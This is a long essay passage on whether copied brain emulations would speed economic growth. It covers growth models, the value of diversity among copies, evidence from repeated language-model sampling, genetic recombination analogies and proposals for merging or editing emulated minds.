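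In the first, the number of machine workers grows very quickly because they are cheap to make. If people save a fifth of their income, output can grow by 30 per cent a year without new ideas, provided that each machine worker costs no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the price in 2023 was also about $15,000, assuming that AI needs as much computing as the brain does. An emulation would probably need much more computing, since it has to reproduce the brain's parts as well as its abilities. At $60,000 each, the price in the earlier example of reinvestment, people would have to save about 53 per cent of their income to get the same growth.

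The second is a very large level effect. If automation makes nine-tenths of all tasks almost free and the rest are only moderately hard to replace, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would exceed 30 per cent a year only if this rise took less than about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this argument least, because nobody knows what fraction of tasks would remain or how long the change would take.

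They also discuss nine objections. They think it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, and point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Britain had given up the bans by the 1840s. They take more seriously the objection that twice as many workers might mean twice as much output but no better products. This objection applies especially to emulations, because if they count as people with needs of their own, copying them could double the economy and leave the average inhabitant no richer.

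More recent work focuses on bottlenecks, which economists now often call weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examined how much of past American growth came from automation. The share given in a Markus' Academy discussion of the work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), was around half. In Jones and Tonetti's account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

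Because weak links limit that benefit, the resulting forecasts are cautious. In one of them, reported by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion becomes visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then and thinks Jones and Tonetti underestimate how fast automation will come. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI may eventually speed up growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of weak links. He notes that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion extremely fast.

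An emulation could take over the kind of task in that example, since a successful emulation of a mathematician could choose the matrix as well as the mathematician did. An emulation would start with nearly all the mental skills of its original, so forecasts in which machines acquire human skills one at a time fit emulations poorly, though weak links in physical work would remain.

The speed of automation matters in other models too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines the opposite case, in which AI systems become more efficient but the tasks that only people can do disappear too slowly and eventually limit all progress. Emulations would have the range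 of human skills from the start, so their growth would depend more on how quickly they became cheap and on whether robots could do the physical work.

### Ideas as combinations of older ideas

The idea production function represents all of the difficulty of research with a single number, *φ*. Models in which new ideas combine old ones are meant to explain what determines *φ*, and they give different predictions about what more researchers would achieve.

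In Weitzman's model, the number of possible pairs of ideas eventually grows extremely fast, but testing them costs money. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which each test costs $1 million, so the entire American economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year. There are 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round of research and 153 million in the sixth. From then on there are more pairs than anyone can afford to test, and growth depends on how much income goes into testing. Each success adds income, which pays for more tests, so the economy grows at a steady rate.

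In Weitzman's model, cheap emulated researchers would raise the growth rate. If they halved the cost of a test, the same income would buy twice as many successes, and growth would be permanently twice as fast. This is a much larger effect than Bloom and colleagues' estimate suggests, but it holds only if the proportion of useful pairs never falls. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth can slow or even stop.

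Charles Jones assumed in 2021 that ideas differ in quality and that very good ones are extremely rare. Suppose the quality of combinations follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the best technology so far scores 0, one new combination in two beats it. When it scores 1, about one in six does, and when it scores 5, it takes more than 3 million attempts on average to beat it. In his model, the number of combinations also grows extremely fast, which offsets the rising number of attempts needed and produces steady growth.

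This works only if people can sort through the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If every combination needs its own test, growth slows and more researchers help little. If the best result so far scores 5, a thousand times as many tests would raise it to only about 6.2, a gain of 24 per cent. Under Bloom and colleagues' estimate, a thousand times as many researchers would produce a ninefold gain.

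Much then depends on how well researchers can tell which combinations are worth trying. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl argue that even very capable machines would eventually be unable to keep track of the possibilities, since just 266 ideas can combine in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the American patent office already sorts inventions into more than 150,000 classes. Any number of emulations could test only a tiny fraction of those combinations. Extra emulations would help most if they were good at picking promising combinations and did not all pick the same ones.

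## Whether copies of the same person would have different ideas

Whether emulated researchers would all pick the same ideas to test depends partly on how many different people they are copied from. According to *Reason*, Hanson thinks only a few hundred people, or perhaps as many as a thousand, would supply the brains for the whole emulation economy, with possibly billions or trillions of copies of each. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. In *The Age of Em*, he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

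An employer who can hire any number of copies of the best accountant has little reason to hire the second best at the same wage, so copies of a few people could end up doing most of the work in each occupation.

In the book, Hanson predicts better and faster innovation, made up mostly of small improvements that arise in practice. In a post for Econlib, Bryan Caplan asks why this pattern wouldn't "reverse due to the homogeneity of the innovators". He doesn't develop the point, but if billions of workers think like the same few hundred people, they may all overlook the same things.

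He had already questioned who those people would be, arguing in his first review for Econlib that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he added that Hanson's entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this.

Hanson's *Caplan on Age of Em* responds point by point to the first review, so it covers obedience but not the variety of ideas. He points out that working habits have varied greatly in the past without making people unrecognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. He also thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are hardly docile. Reason's review comes closest to giving his answer on variety. It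 reports his belief that a thousand or so highly productive people would provide all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs. *The Age of Em* adds that work teams would tend to combine different thinking styles and sources of information. A typical team would then include members of several clans and be less uniform than a group of copies of one person.

### When a million copies are worth ten people

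The harm from uniformity is easiest to calculate when a group averages its members' judgements. Suppose *N* people estimate how long a project will take. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the expected squared error of the average is *N* times smaller than that of one person. If they all tend to be too optimistic, averaging doesn't remove the optimism.

Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If one person's expected squared error is *σ*², the average has an expected squared error of

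*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*

A group of *n* people with unrelated errors would have *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | 10 minds are worth | 1,000 minds are worth | A million minds are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
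| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of a group's members have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is never more accurate than 1/*ρ* independent people, however large it is. For example, a million copies whose errors correlate at only 0.1 are no more accurate than ten independent people.

Correlated errors would be less of a problem for emulations than they seem if enough different people were copied, because ordinary people's errors are correlated too. If the errors of two copies of the same person correlate at 0.8 and those of two different people at 0.1, a very large number of copies of one person is equivalent to only 1.25 people whose errors are independent. Copies of ten people are equivalent to 5.9, and copies of a thousand people to 9.9, which is almost the same as the figure of ten for eight billion different people.

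Caplan's objection is therefore weak if a thousand reasonably different people contribute to a decision. It is much stronger if one or two clans dominate a field, or if employers select people who are more alike than usual. If the errors of the thousand chosen people correlated at 0.3, all their copies together would be worth only 3.3 independent people.

The formula doesn't apply to divided labour. If a thousand copies of an engineer each design a different part of a power station, they do the work of a thousand engineers, however alike they are. Their similarity may even help, because each can guess how the others will approach their parts.

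It also does not apply to a search in which one success is enough. Suppose a chemist has one chance in a thousand of finding a useful reaction in a month, by luck. If a thousand copies try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 copies it is over 99 per cent. But if the chemist's training or habits of thought rule the reaction out, no number of copies will find it, and adding one different chemist would be more useful than adding a million copies.

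Copies are also likely to try the same promising approaches first, which would mean a low *λ* in the idea production function.

### What human groups show

Even quite different people often make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. This suggests that a discovery often depends more on what people already know than on who makes it. If so, a uniform population would lose less than Caplan fears.

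But such coincidences don't require people to think alike. If a thousand people each choose one at random from a thousand equally accessible discoveries, about 368 discoveries go unfound, 368 have one finder and 264 have several. If copies all preferred the same hundred discoveries, they would leave at least 900 unfound. A list of coincidences also can't include discoveries that nobody made because everyone was looking elsewhere.

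In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known argument for diversity. In their computer model, problem solvers search for the highest score on a ring of 2,000 points with random scores. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11, moves forward by one of them whenever this leads to a higher score, and stops when none of them does. In a group, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped. A group of ten solvers chosen at random beat a group of the ten best individuals by about two points on a scale of 100. The best individuals tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

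The mathematician Abigail Thompson severely criticised this work in 2014. Hong and Page had also published a theorem, which she thought followed almost trivially from its assumptions. The theorem assumes a population so large that the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of the single best one. It also assumes that wherever a solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can find an improvement. These assumptions guarantee that the copies do worse than a diverse group. Thompson argued that the computer model shows the benefit of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people.

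Her criticism is a convincing warning against applying the theorem to ordinary hiring, because a firm's ten best applicants are not clones. But in an emulation economy they could be, which would make the theorem's strange assumption true. The other assumption would still be doubtful, since there may be problems on which nobody can make progress.

Research on cultural evolution gives a different reason to value variety. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich (2016) described societies as collective brains and argued that innovation depends on how many people learn from each other, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) traces innovations to lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations. Copying emulations would greatly increase the number of minds and transmit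 skills perfectly, but it would also reduce the differences between minds and remove the lucky mistakes that people make when they learn from each other.

In an experiment that Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues published in 2014, participants learned to use image-editing software from earlier participants. Skill rose over ten laboratory generations when each learner could study the work of five predecessors, but not when each could study the work of only one. Presumably the learners with five teachers could combine the best of what each had worked out. Five newly made copies of one teacher would all know the same things, so a learner would have little to combine.

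Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found in 2016 that groups can also lose variety by sharing too much. Participants developed remedies for a virtual virus, either in groups where everyone could see everyone else's results or in equally large groups that were only partly connected. In the fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best and soon worked on similar remedies. The partly connected groups kept more approaches in use and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group achieved. The task rewarded combining separate lines of work, so the result may not hold for problems with one obvious route to the answer. But it suggests that who talks to whom can matter as much as how different the people are, and an owner of emulations could easily keep groups of copies apart.

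### What copies of AI models show

Nobody can yet test copies of a person, but researchers can run the same language model on one problem thousands of times. The attempts differ only because the software chooses words partly at random. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counted how many problems a model solved in at least one of many independent attempts.

| Model and task | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in many attempts |
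|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% in 250 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% in 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% in 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% in 10,000 |

Repeated attempts by the same system can find solutions that a single attempt would miss. The 57 per cent for mathematics may overstate the model's ability, because a wrong argument can lead to the right final answer and 10,000 attempts allow many lucky guesses. Tests of whether a program works are harder to pass by luck. The problems in the last row were too hard for the models, and more attempts didn't help.

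*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the overall gains come so gradually. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls quickly with more attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 50 attempts only about 0.5 per cent of the time. With a one-in-10,000 chance, it fails all 50 about 99.5 per cent of the time. As attempts multiply, the problems left unsolved are mostly those with a very low chance of success. The first few hundred copies of a researcher might similarly solve most of what that researcher could plausibly solve, and later copies would add much less.

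Finding a solution is also different from recognising it. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. When they had to select one answer, either by taking the most common or by using another model to choose, the best improvement was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Taking the most common answer fails when most attempts make the same mistake, and more attempts from the same model don't correct it. Copies of a person would have the same difficulty wherever they had to judge an idea without a reliable test. They would do better in software, where tests can check a program, than in choosing which theory to spend ten years on.

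Those tasks have right answers, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company produced exactly the same motto.

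In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, but dispute what it means. Two answers to the same request share a topic and style, so they score highly even if they express different ideas. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, though less than the original comparison suggests.

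Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. The answers also included many rarer images, such as pickpockets, weavers and glaciers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They point out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be, and people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. They tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of them came from language models.

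These experiments are most relevant to emulations that have just started up and receive identical instructions. They are weak evidence about copies that have spent years in different jobs, because the language models had no separate experience between attempts. A language model also learns from the writing of millions of people, so it may have more approaches to draw on than any single person. In that case, repeated attempts by one model would overstate what copies of one researcher could find. On the other hand, a researcher can work on a problem for months and change direction after a failure, which the models in these tests mostly couldn't do.

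The resemblance between different models is also relevant to choosing whom to scan. Companies built these models separately, but probably from much of the same material. A thousand brilliant people from the same few universities might likewise have less variety than you would expect in a group that large.

### Exceptional people or different people

Copying exceptional researchers has an advantage, since their emulations need about as much hardware as those of ordinary researchers. Choosing ordinary researchers would therefore save little or no money. AI companies face a different choice, because better models often cost more to run. In one comparison by Brown and colleagues, five attempts by a cheap model solved 29.6 per cent of software problems for $10.80 in total, while single attempts by two stronger models solved 24 per cent for $39 and 26.7 per cent for $51.

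Variety becomes valuable when further copies of the best person stop helping. Suppose enough copies of an exceptional chemist could solve 60 per cent of the open problems in a field, and enough copies of a good chemist could solve 30 per cent. If the problems each person can solve are unrelated, copies of three different good chemists could together solve 66 per cent, slightly more than copies of the exceptional one. Copies of two different exceptional chemists could solve 84 per cent. In reality, the second chemist would add less, because a problem that defeats one expert is likely to defeat others too. Even so, copying a second or a tenth exceptional person would often be better than making another billion copies of the first, and there would be no need to scan mediocre people for the sake of variety.

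Competition might not produce that mixture. If one clan of chemists is 2 per cent more productive than the next, every laboratory that looks only at its own output has a reason to hire that clan. If they all do, the whole field has one person's blind spots. If a laboratory hired a different clan and made a discovery, much of the benefit would go to others who used the idea. Laboratories would have more reason to look for unusual people if there were strong patents or prizes, or if their teams needed several ways of thinking for everyday work.

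### How quickly copies would grow apart

Teaching copies different things could take very little training per worker. An owner could train a thousand copies of a gifted 20-year-old in different specialities for ten subjective years each, then make a thousand copies of each specialist. The 10,000 years of training would average less than four days for each of the million resulting workers. At 1,000 times human speed, the whole programme would take less than four calendar days.

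This would give the clan a thousand sets of knowledge but perhaps not a thousand temperaments, because the specialists would still share one person's strengths, tastes and tolerance for risk. They would start out more alike than identical twins, since they would share all their memories as well as their genes. If two copies of a 50-year-old worked separately for five subjective years, they would still have about nine-tenths of their remembered lives in common. That is a crude measure of similarity, since one book or conversation can redirect a career. Nobody has evidence about how quickly copied minds would start to have different ideas, and the rate would probably vary by field.

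Hanson describes some conditions that would make copies differ and others that would keep them alike. According to the summary of *The Age of Em* archived at gwern.net, newly copied teams would quickly develop distinct cultures. But Hanson also expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing with each other, and he expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, with many tasks taking a subjective hour. A copy that exists for an hour has hardly any time to become different, and what it learns is lost unless it leaves a record. The variety would therefore have to come mainly from the longer-lived emulations that give these copies their tasks.

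Operators could also try to create variety by telling half the copies that an approach works and the other half that it fails, then seeing what each group does with the assumption. Telling copies to be original may achieve less. When Schaeffer and colleagues told language models to avoid clichés or the obvious answer, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The wording became much more varied, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

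Having different experiences seems more likely to give copies new ideas than being told to be different, provided that they spend enough time apart. But the longer they stay apart, the more each one knows that the others don't, and the harder it becomes to combine their discoveries in one mind.

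## Whether what separate copies learn can be combined

On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, commenters on his 2022 post about meta-innovation disagreed about what copying can spread. One asked how two factories could spread both of their improvements if each found a slightly different one at the same time. Another saw no difficulty, because an owner could staff a new factory with exact copies of a productive factory's workers.

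Both views are partly right. In the earlier example of the casting and cooling methods, the owner could fill any number of factories with copies of either staff. But no worker would know both methods unless someone taught the casters about cooling or merged what the two staffs knew.

### How exchanging genes speeds up evolution

Organisms that reproduce by copying themselves have the same problem. Suppose one bacterium gains a mutation that helps it digest sugar, and another gains one that helps it survive heat. Their descendants compete, and if the two families can't exchange genes, the fitter one eventually crowds out the other. The surviving family can then gain the lost mutation only if it arises again. Sex, or any other way of recombining genes, lets one descendant inherit both mutations.

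Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller made this argument independently, and biologists call it the Fisher–Muller hypothesis. *The maintenance of sex* explains that two such mutations have to spread through a clonal population one after the other. If each takes 300 generations to spread, ten of them could take up to 3,000 generations in a clonal population, but not much more than 300 if they spread together. The hypothesis requires large populations and high mutation rates, because otherwise useful mutations seldom compete.

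In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (2007), Cooper tested this with 32 populations of *E. coli* bacteria. Half carried a piece of DNA that lets one cell pass genes to another, and the rest carried a disabled version. Half of each group also lacked a repair gene, so they mutated about 30 times as often. After 1,000 generations, Cooper measured how much fitter each population was than its ancestors.

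| Mutation rate | Gain in fitness with gene exchange | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 29% |
| High | 43% | 32% |

Gene exchange helped much more where mutations were common, as the hypothesis predicts. Cooper also followed useful mutations in one gene, which took an average of 300 generations to go from first detection to complete takeover with gene exchange and 900 without it. In two populations without exchange, the carriers started 3 to 5 per cent fitter than their rivals but later lost that lead because the rivals had gained other improvements. These times come from only six populations, but they fit the overall result.

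An emulation economy would resemble the populations with many mutations, since billions of copies could be making small discoveries at the same time. But even at the high mutation rate, exchanging genes increased the bacteria's gain in fitness by only about a third. Cooper warns that recombination may not help much if mutations are useful only alongside the genes they arose with. Similarly, the new casting method might work only with the old way of cooling.

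Sex can also separate good mutations from harmful ones. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, attribute the advantage of sex in their yeast populations to this. In an experiment on small algae-eating animals, *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* instead found that joining useful variants mattered early, and suggests that clearing out harmful ones may matter more later. Copied minds would need both to combine their useful knowledge and to separate it from their errors. For example, the best expert on cooling may be wrong about alloys, and every copy of that expert would start with the same mistake.

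Much of the early benefit of merging emulations might come from combining what different people already knew when they were scanned, rather than from new discoveries. The analogy is with evolution. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments, concludes that when a population already contains plenty of variety, selection acts on that before it acts on new mutations, and that sex makes this selection more efficient.

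In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson lists sex among the innovations that did not seem to change the growth rate. But his figures can't show whether innovation sped up when sex began, because those for the time before humans track the largest animal brains over the last half billion years, and sex is far older than that. The example is therefore little evidence about whether merging minds would change the growth rate.

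### Ten skills in one mind

Ten copies of an emulation could each spend five subjective years learning a different skill. At 1,000 times human speed, they would all finish in less than two days, and the owner could immediately copy any of them. But one mind would need fifty subjective years to learn all ten skills, unless somebody could merge the ten brains.

Both plans use fifty subjective years of computing. The single learner takes 18 calendar days instead of two, and the owner can then make as many copies of it as the hardware allows. That delay would matter in an economy that doubled every month, but not much in one that doubled every year. The bigger problem is that the learner ages by fifty years. Learning a thousand skills would take it 5,000 subjective years, and Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries.

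But an owner may not need a mind that knows everything, because most ideas that combine fields probably combine only two or three. Suppose separate copies have already learned a thousand skills between them, and the owner trains a new specialist for every possible combination by teaching one more skill to a copy that has the others.

| Skills in one mind | Possible combinations | Extra training, in subjective years | Time needed on hardware that could run a billion emulations at human speed |
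|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 2.5 million | 22 hours |
| 3 | 166 million | 830 million | 10 months |
| 4 | 41 billion | 207 billion | 207 years |

A large emulation economy could therefore train somebody in every pair of skills without merging any brains. It could also cover most of the useful groups of three and four, since it could skip the unpromising ones. Merging would be most valuable for problems that require one mind to understand many fields in depth.

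The table also assumes that every learner takes five years. If an expert could teach a skill in a tenth of that time, one copy could learn its own skill in five years and then the other nine skills in half a year each, so it would have all ten after nine and a half years.

The parallel with genetics is incomplete mainly because copies of a person, unlike bacteria, could teach each other. They could talk, publish, build tools and work in teams. Companies already learn cheaply from each other in this way. Digitopoly's *Spillovers, Bottlenecks, and More Invention After Invention* (2025) describes how Threadless watched online sales platforms such as Shopify and Etsy, noticed that none catered specifically for graphic artists, and built an early version of a service for them within a year.

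Owners could also combine workers without combining their minds, for example by staffing a third factory with the casting crew from the first and the cooling crew from the second. This works if different people do the two jobs, but not if both improvements change how the same machinist has to think. A losing family of bacteria dies out, but an operator can save the staff of a losing factory and restart them later to teach what they know.

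Copies might also be unusually willing to share what they learn. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that minds with very similar concepts should misunderstand each other less, which would help copies communicate.

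None of this helps much when neither side knows what to ask. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine a connection between economics and physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice. The physicist could explain the relevant physics to the economist, but neither knows which part is relevant. If their minds merged, they might notice the connection easily.

### Proposals for joining minds

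Sotala and Valpola use "coalescence" to mean connecting two or more brains until each can consciously recall what the others know. They consider three ways to do it.

The first is to wire two living brains together. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, so a link between brains would probably need at least millions of connections. The electrode implants Sotala and Valpola describe had about a hundred contacts or fewer. When surgeons cut the fibres between the halves, the patient seems to have two separate streams of attention. Sotala and Valpola infer that connecting two brains would produce one mind with a single stream. An employer who merged two specialists this way would have one worker with broader expertise instead of two workers, so it would make sense to copy both specialists first and merge only the copies.

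The second is an "exocortex", an artificial extension that gradually learns to work with the brain. Several streams of attention could run at once and share one memory, because whatever one stream learned would change connections that all of them used.

The third is to emulate both brains first. If Albert's and Bob's brains run on the same computer, a programmer can connect a neuron in one to a neuron in the other as easily as connecting two neurons in the same brain. This avoids surgery, but Bob's brain would still have to learn what Albert's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year would pass in about nine hours, so the delay in real time would be short. But if joining two minds took as long as teaching one of them the other's skill, it would save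 no training time.

They suggest a standard interface to avoid repeating this work. Each mind would learn a common code once, much as people learn a language, and could then link to strangers immediately.

Sotala describes a more selective method, in which digital minds would share skills as self-contained modules. In the extreme case, a whole population could rely on a few modules and learn very little for itself. This would solve the problem of the two factories, since the owner could install the cooling skill in the casters without changing the rest of their minds. But somebody would first have to find the skill in an expert's mind, and there may be no separate part to copy, because an expert on cooling uses sight, language, hand movements and years of memories about metal.

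### Matching one brain to another

Two people who know the same fact store it in different neural connections. Their brains have similar large regions, but a particular neuron in one has no exact counterpart in the other. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that downloading large amounts of knowledge from one brain to another is probably infeasible, because each brain has its own format and meaning is probably spread across patterns in a great many neurons.

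Copies of one brain avoid the first part of this problem. At the moment of copying, every connection in one has an exact counterpart in the other. If the two then learn different skills, an operator could try adding both sets of changes to the original:

merged strength = original strength + change in copy 1 + change in copy 2

Adding both copies' changes to the original brain might work while the changes were few, but it can produce behaviour that neither copy had. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs reach a total of 1, and a certain smell gives it 0.6 in the original brain. Training raises the total to 0.9 in each copy, so the neuron does not fire in either. In the merged brain, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.2, so the neuron fires.

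Direct clashes become more common as the copies learn more. The next table assumes that training changes a random selection of connections in each copy.

| Connections changed in each copy | Share of these also changed in one other copy | Share also changed in at least one of nine others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 87% |

Nobody knows which row would be realistic for five years of study. Copies that learned related skills would probably overlap more than this, because they would use the same parts of the brain. Brains also grow new connections and lose old ones, so the copies would gradually match less closely. Engineers can already merge some artificial neural networks that began as copies, but nobody has shown that brains would tolerate being merged.

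Recent copies should therefore be the easiest minds to merge, but they also have the least to gain from merging. An operator might merge them every subjective day, before their differences grew large. That would keep their knowledge combined, but it would also stop them from developing the separate approaches that make a group of copies useful.

Trial and error would help in working out how to merge copies. Sotala and Valpola cite Shulman's point that operators could alter many copies of an emulation, test them, delete the failures and continue with the successes. The emulations would have to accept being deleted, and merging two new specialists might require new tests even if earlier merges had worked.

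Sotala and Valpola leave open whether merging can transfer memories without the values and goals of the person who had them. They warn that an enemy might create a flawed mind solely to join and damage a merged group. Even so, they think minds willing to merge might outcompete those that refused, and they compare the merging minds to bacteria that take in useful genes without preserving a fixed genetic identity.

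### Hanson's two guesses

Hanson thinks emulations might find other ways to share what they know. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he notes that around the middle of each past era, people developed one innovation in calculating and one in communicating. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. He offers two guesses about what emulations might add.

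One possibility is a better language for expressing and manipulating something like brain states. Emulations could use it to share thoughts or to pass some of their thinking to other hardware. A commenter under the post suggests that an operator might begin a translation by recording how two brains respond to the same sight and working out a rule that converts one response into the other. If one brain had never seen the thing, the operator could try to approximate it from things that brain had seen. This is a plausible way to match simple perceptions, but an expert's skill may have no close equivalent in a beginner's brain.

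The other guess is something like a combinatorial prediction market. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and the price is an estimate of its probability. A combinatorial market also lets them bet on combinations, such as whether defects will halve if a factory adopts both the new casting method and the new cooling method. Each staff could bet based on what it knew, and the owner could use the price to decide whether the combination was worth testing. The market would pool their beliefs, but the casters still wouldn't know how to cool the part.

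If the new pair followed the pattern of writing and computers, a language for brain states would help bring about whatever came after emulations, without making the emulation economy grow faster. Yet his 2022 post suggests that direct transfer of brain states could cause the next great jump in growth. He calls the pattern a weak inference from three cases, so both guesses are weakly supported.

### Copying as a way to spread skills

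Even if nobody ever learns to merge minds, copying a trained worker may be a new way to spread innovations. People have long spread skills by moving. The Foundation for American Innovation's *unstable diffusion* describes how Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in the English textile industry, helped start textile manufacturing in America while Britain was trying to keep its machinery at home. Francis Cabot Lowell got into British factories and memorised the design of their equipment. Copies of an emulated Slater could start work in a thousand factories at once while the original stayed where he was.

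A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that copying emulations would spread knowledge more cheaply than any earlier method. The commenter assumes another copy costs nothing, which overlooks the hardware, but the basic point is right. Another commenter describes history as a series of better ways to transmit knowledge, first through genes, then language, then lasting objects and institutions, and then systematic methods with few errors. The next step would be to transmit it without loss. People can already copy data perfectly, but each person still has to learn how to use it, whereas a copied emulation would already know how.

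Hanson's own list of meta-innovations starts with natural selection, and the earliest organisms presumably reproduced by copying themselves whole. If that counts as spreading innovations, copying an engineer should count too, even though it doesn't combine one engineer's knowledge with another's.

It is harder to say whether instant copying would raise the growth rate, because training people is only part of what slows the spread of a new method. Suppose a method takes ten years to reach most factories, with four years for training and six for persuading owners, replacing equipment and adapting to local conditions. Instant copying would cut this to six years. Emulated managers and engineers might shorten the other stages too, but mainly by working faster.

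Copying would also spread mistakes. One commenter objects that faster diffusion spreads bad ideas as quickly as good ones, and another replies that this has always been true and that diffusion has still sped up enormously. The reply is fair for methods that people can examine and adopt in part. But an owner who copies a worker can't leave out the bad habits the way a reader can ignore a bad chapter in a manual, and has to retrain the copy or find a way to edit its brain.

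## Whether emulated brains can be altered and improved

An operator could change any connection in an emulated brain as easily as a number in a spreadsheet. Knowing which connections to change would be difficult, because someone can copy a brain accurately without understanding how it works. The argument that emulations would only multiply existing minds depends on this difficulty, since it holds only if little useful variation can arise inside an emulated brain.

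### Brains as legacy software

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) expands on his comparison of the brain to tangled machine code. Suppose someone gave you dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs. You have only the machine code, not the readable version the programmers wrote. You could run the programs, but it would be very hard to work out from them how to write a general financial program of your own. Hanson thinks designing a generic mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason.

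Rafal Smigrodzki, the other participant, objects that brains organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, so an engineer would need to know only those. He also thinks brains have separable parts, and his example is an implant that uses a few hundred electrodes and some software to move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord and several brain regions. Hanson answers that one example doesn't show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether a few principles would be enough without masses of detail. Hanson is right about the example, because reading a decision to move an arm is much easier than improving the part of the brain that makes decisions.

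The comparison has its own weakness, though, because brains tolerate damage better than most software does. People often recover well from small strokes, whereas one wrong character can stop a program. Brains might therefore also tolerate experiments better.

Tolerating a change is still not the same as benefiting from it. Ronald Fisher, one of the two biologists behind the argument about sex and mutation, worked out in 1930 how often a random change should help. He imagined an organism with *n* independent traits, each of which has a best value. The organism is at a distance *d* from the best overall design, and a mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The chance that the mutation brings it closer to the best design is roughly the chance that a draw from a bell curve lands more than *x* standard deviations above the average, where

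*x* = (*r* / *d*) × √*n* / 2

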